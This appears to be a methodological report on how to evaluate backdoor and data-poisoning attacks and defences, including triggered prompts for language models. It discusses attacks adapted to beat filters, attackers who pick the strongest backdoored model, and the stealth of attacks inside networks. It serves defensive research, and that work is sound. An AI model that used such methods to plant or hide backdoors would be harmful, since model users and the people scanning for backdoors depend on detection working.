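When researchers simplify their experiments, they can hinder an attacker as well as help one. For example, they often use small datasets to save time. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison rate at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The clean-label backdoor succeeded 6% of the time with 500 images, 4% with 20,000 and 92% with 50,000, so testing only up to 20,000 would have made it look ineffective. Larger training sets did not always help the attacker, however. One of the triggerless attacks fell from 100% to 26% over the same range, and under the benchmark's stricter conditions the clean-label backdoor did not exceed 5% at any size.

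Realistic triggers can also defeat defences that work in simpler tests. Wenger and colleagues tried four defences against their physical triggers, including Spectral Signatures, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, and none performed as expected. These defences rely on poisoned images producing different activity inside the network from clean ones. They often do when the trigger is a square of pixels pasted into a corner, but the researchers found that this wasn't the case for real objects on people's faces.

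A company that keeps its training data closed may still download a model that someone else trained. In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tune models from third parties, and only 24.3% said they use no third-party models. An attacker who publishes a model can realistically use the high poison rates that look unrealistic for an outsider.

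Correcting only the assumptions that favour the attacker can therefore make a risk estimate too low. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has a 1% chance per year of a successful attack through its training data and a 3% chance through the models it downloads, for a total of about 4%. An idealised study of data poisoning might put the first risk at 10%, more than twice the total. Correcting that figure to 1% but ignoring the downloaded models would give an estimate of only a quarter of the total risk.

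## What must an evaluation test and report to support its conclusion?

Most tests of backdoor defences use small pictures and old attacks. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers that proposed a defence, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K. (They write in their conclusion that 73% used *only* those two, but the first claim is more plausible because most of the papers used three datasets.) The two most common attacks, BadNets and one that blends a faint image over the whole picture, both date from 2017. None of the five most common is newer than 2021.

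Researchers also left out results that readers need. About 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported the attack success rate (ASR), but only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since a detector that only flags a model doesn't change its accuracy. About 5% of papers reported running time, nine measured how well hidden the attacks were, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

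Many papers also omitted the attack's success rate without the defence. In Abad and colleagues' own experiments, the clean-label attack Narcissus succeeded less than 0.2% of the time on MNIST with no defence, so any defence would have seemed to stop it.

Their main recommendations respond to these gaps.

| Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|
| Publish source code | Other researchers can check the results and run further tests |
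| Study more defences that act before or during training | Nearly 60% act afterwards, when the attack has already succeeded |
| Vary the datasets, networks and attacks instead of adding more of the same | A defence may depend on features of one network design |
| Include attacks that hide in different ways | Few defences work against every kind of hiding |
| Report running time, with and without the defence, on the same hardware | Some defences are too slow to use |
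| Report accuracy when there is no backdoor | A defence can damage a clean model |
| Test simple, difficult and adaptive attacks | Stopping a difficult attack does not guarantee stopping a simple one |
| Tune and check the defence on several datasets | Settings that suit one dataset often fail on another |
| Repeat runs and report the spread | ASR can vary widely between identical experiments |
| Agree on standard tests | Researchers waste computing time repeating one another's work |

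This is good advice, but following all of it takes a lot of computing time. Abad and colleagues used up the annual allowance of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. They suggest a public list of baseline results, so that new papers don't have to rerun every older defence. This would save a lot of work, but researchers would still need to test each new defence with new attacks.

The advice on hidden attacks is harder to follow than it looks. Abad and colleagues name Grond as an attack that is hard to spot in the image, the network's internal activity and its weights. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, measured the traces left by ten attacks and found that none was the best hidden in all three places. Grond left the smallest traces in the weights but was only moderately well hidden in the place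 where it did worst. Attacks that changed the image least tended to leave slightly larger traces in the weights.

A failed attack also leaves few traces. At a low poison rate on one dataset, BppAttack left some of the smallest traces inside the network, but its attack success rate was only 1%. Tajalli and colleagues therefore advise against calling an attack stealthy without reporting its success rate.

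### Attackers in rows, defences in columns

A grid makes it easier to see which attacks an evaluation has tested against which defences. The percentages in this one are invented. The first four rows give success rates, and the last two give results for an unattacked model.

| | No defence | Data filter | Fine-tuning on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web author | 60% | 55% | 10% |
| Contractor, simple attack | 95% | 5% | 40% |
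| Contractor, attack adapted to the filter | 80% | 75% | 30% |
| Publisher of model weights | 99% | does not apply | 85% |
| No attacker: target behaviour with the trigger | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| No attacker: clean accuracy | 90% | 88% | 84% |

Without a defence, the contractor's simple attack does better than the adapted one, by 95% to 80%. With the filter, the adapted attack does better, by 75% to 5%, and the web author also does better than the simple attack. Ranking these attacks only on undefended models would therefore have led the company to worry most about the simple attack, which the filter mostly stops.

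Each cell supports a conclusion about only one attack and one defence under the conditions of the test. The 5% success rate shows that the filter stops the simple attack, but not that it stops the contractor, who can switch to the adapted attack and succeed 75% of the time.

Each row shows how much each defence weakens one attack. The filter lowers the simple attack's success rate by 90 percentage points and the adapted attack's by 5. Differences between rows are harder to interpret. The publisher's 85% after fine-tuning may be higher than the contractor's 40% because the publisher controls the training, uses more poisoned data or has a better method. An evaluator would have to keep everything else the same to attribute the gap to the attackers' knowledge.

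Each column shows the best tested attack against one defence. The contractor's best success rates are 95% with no defence, 75% with the filter and 40% with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is therefore the better defence against the contractor so far, although the filter has the lowest single success rate. But this comparison favours fine-tuning, because only the filter has been tested against an attack designed to defeat it. An attack designed to survive fine-tuning might succeed far more than 40% of the time.

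The average of a column is useful only if the weights reflect how often each attack happens. The three attack success rates with the filter average 45%, but no attacker in the grid has that rate. The empty cell is there because the publisher's data never passes through the company's filter, so a company that relied on the filter alone would face the undefended rate of 99%, not 0%. A company that wanted to use both defences would need another column, because their combined effect can't be inferred from the separate results.

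In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found real reversals of this kind. They compared eight attacks on image classifiers, including BadNets and Latent Backdoor, which is designed to survive later training. For each attack, the table gives averages over ten models that classify small colour photographs. Projection redraws each image to look more like ordinary images, which may remove the trigger.

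| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR after projection | ASR after Fine-Pruning | Triggered images that STRIP caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.3% | 87.3% | 10.4% | 7% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100% | 57.4% | 72.4% | 91% |

Latent Backdoor is the stronger attack against Fine-Pruning, while BadNets is stronger against STRIP and Projection. STRIP caught only 7% of the BadNets images at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of clean images, which is hardly better than guessing. Projection also lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points, while Fine-Pruning barely changed it.

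### How precise is a success rate?

Suppose a backdoor works on 67 of 100 triggered prompts. The ASR is 67%, but another 100 prompts would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty comes from testing a limited number of prompts. The Wilson interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes as more reliable for small samples than the usual textbook formula, is

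(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured rate, n the number of tests and z = 1.96. With p = 0.67 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 57% to 75%. The textbook formula gives almost the same answer here, but the two differ more for small samples and extreme rates. For a rate of 88% on 30 cases, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives 76% to 99.6% by the textbook formula and 72% to 95.5% by Wilson's.

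The calculation assumes 100 independent tests. Ten tries at each of ten prompts would not be independent if some prompts nearly always triggered the backdoor and others hardly ever did. If every try at a prompt gave the same result, the 100 tries would amount to only ten observations. Seven successes out of ten give an interval of 40% to 89%.

The interval also covers only one trained model. Suppose a researcher repeats the training five times, tests each model on 100 prompts, and gets success rates of 41%, 59%, 67%, 80% and 88%. The average is still 67%. Treating the results as 500 independent tests would give an interval of 63% to 71%, which is much too narrow. Treating the five models as the observations gives

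67 ± 2.78 × 18.4/√5,

or roughly 44% to 90%. Here 18.4 is the standard deviation of the five rates, and 2.78 is the multiplier for a sample of five. Testing each model on thousands more prompts would hardly narrow this interval. The researcher would have to train more models, which is why papers on large models so often report a single run, as Hu and colleagues did for each lower poison rate.

Results for language models often have another source of error, because a second model judges whether each attack succeeded. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that statistical tests run directly on such judgements can produce false findings, even when the judge agrees closely with people. A larger sample doesn't remove the judge's bias. Researchers can correct the result by having people label a small part of the sample and using those labels to estimate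 the bias. According to Arawjo, only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

### Average or worst case?

Attackers can choose their poisoned examples, and some choices work far better than others. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that a defender who tests only random choices can seriously underestimate the worst case. A contractor can search for the best set of poisoned examples but cannot control how the developer's training run turns out. The appropriate figure for this attacker is therefore the best set's success rate, averaged over several training runs. A publisher of model weights can train 20 models and release the one with the strongest backdoor, so the figure for the publisher should use the best run as well as the best set.

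Picking the highest score from many trials exaggerates the worst case. If a researcher tests 100 sets of poisoned examples on 100 prompts each, and every set has a true success rate of 50%, the best set will probably score about 62% by luck alone. The researcher should test that set again, on new prompts and in new training runs, and report the new result.

An average over random choices is still useful for estimating the damage from attackers who don't search. An evaluation can report both figures, as long as it makes clear which attacker each one applies to.

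### Tuning and cost

A new method can beat an old one because its developers spent longer tuning it. Abad and colleagues recommend either using default settings for every defence or tuning them all with the same effort. Tuning them all equally is the better way to find out what each defence can do. The same rule should apply to attacks, because a carefully tuned defence will look good against an untuned attack.

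Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn against choosing a threshold on the same data later used to measure performance, because a real user can't do this. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) tunes its own detector and the ones it is compared with on a separate set of 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. This avoids part of the problem and makes the comparison fairer, but few companies have that many backdoored models for tuning.

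An evaluation should also report, alongside an attack's success rate, how many poisoned examples and trial runs the attack took, how much computing time it used and what access it required. It is best to report success rates under several limits on these resources, since the ranking of attacks can depend on the limits, as it did in Muhamed and colleagues' tests.

Defences also add running time, though Pang and colleagues describe it as marginal for most of them. In their tests, STRIP took 0.2 seconds per image, but NEO, another run-time check, took 7.7 seconds, which would be too slow to be useful in a moving car.

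### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a model-sharing site scans 10,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor. The detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are true. This is the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson applied to intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022) found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers still had no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

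The detector is still of some use. A model that passes the scan has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of having a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 before. The site could also run another test on the 509 flagged models. If that test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 8 backdoored and 25 clean models would remain, few enough for experts to examine. In practice, if one detector wrongly flags a clean model, another may well do the same.

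For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below even 0.1%, an evaluation would have to test about 3,000 clean models and get no false alarms. Microsoft's scanner produced no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is far too few to show this.

Laboratory tests usually have a very different mix of backdoored and clean models. In the tuning set of 864 backdoored and 160 clean models, the site's detector would raise about 778 true alarms and 8 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be true. Arp and colleagues recommend reporting this share, called precision, but warn that it misleads when attacks are more common in the test than in reality. Nobody knows how common backdoored models are, so an evaluation should report the detection and false-alarm rates separately, with the number of models used to measure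 each, and calculate precision for several plausible base rates.

A detector's false-alarm rate can depend on which clean models are in the test. Khilar found that a method that searches for triggers in a model's weights flagged two of six clean models that were trained differently from the models used to calibrate it. Correcting for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, but with only six models, the true rate could still be almost 40%.

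A defence's results can also vary with the random seed used in training. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a filter tested on a clean dataset in five runs that differed only in random seed. It removed no images in three runs and flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images in the other two.

Detection rates depend just as much on the attack. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) notes that the papers introducing earlier detectors used much higher poison rates than its own main tests, and reported much higher detection rates. Raising the poison rate to 10% in its own experiments sharply improved detection. Readers can therefore infer little about subtler attacks from a detection rate reported without a poison rate.

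### What to publish

General standards for testing AI cover only part of what a backdoor evaluation must test and report. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* addresses statistical problems such as hidden assumptions and badly measured uncertainty. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial testing, so it contains no advice on which attackers to include.

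Tajalli and colleagues suggest that reports on backdoor attacks give the threat model and poison rate alongside the clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR), then describe the traces the attack leaves in the image and in the network's internal activity and weights. A reader would also need the number of poisoned samples, the results for clean models, the number of training runs and the resources the attack requires.

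Researchers can meet these requirements without publishing a working attack on a product that people use. Abad and colleagues want every attack paper to include source code, which is reasonable for old attacks on research datasets. Tajalli and colleagues released their code, backdoored classifiers and poisoned images, which would be of little use to a criminal. It would be riskier to release poisoned examples tuned to a commercial fine-tuning service, or a tool that plants backdoors in popular open models. In those cases, researchers could publish the measurements, warn the affected company, and give the working material only to a few others who agree to repeat the experiment.

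Keeping attacks private also limits what others can test. Pang and colleagues point out that TrojAI, a US government programme, scored detectors on more than 10,000 backdoored models without revealing the attacks behind them. Its organisers could compare detectors, but outsiders could not use the platform to test adaptive attacks because its attacks were fixed.

There is less reason to withhold a defence, since its developers are asking other people to rely on it.
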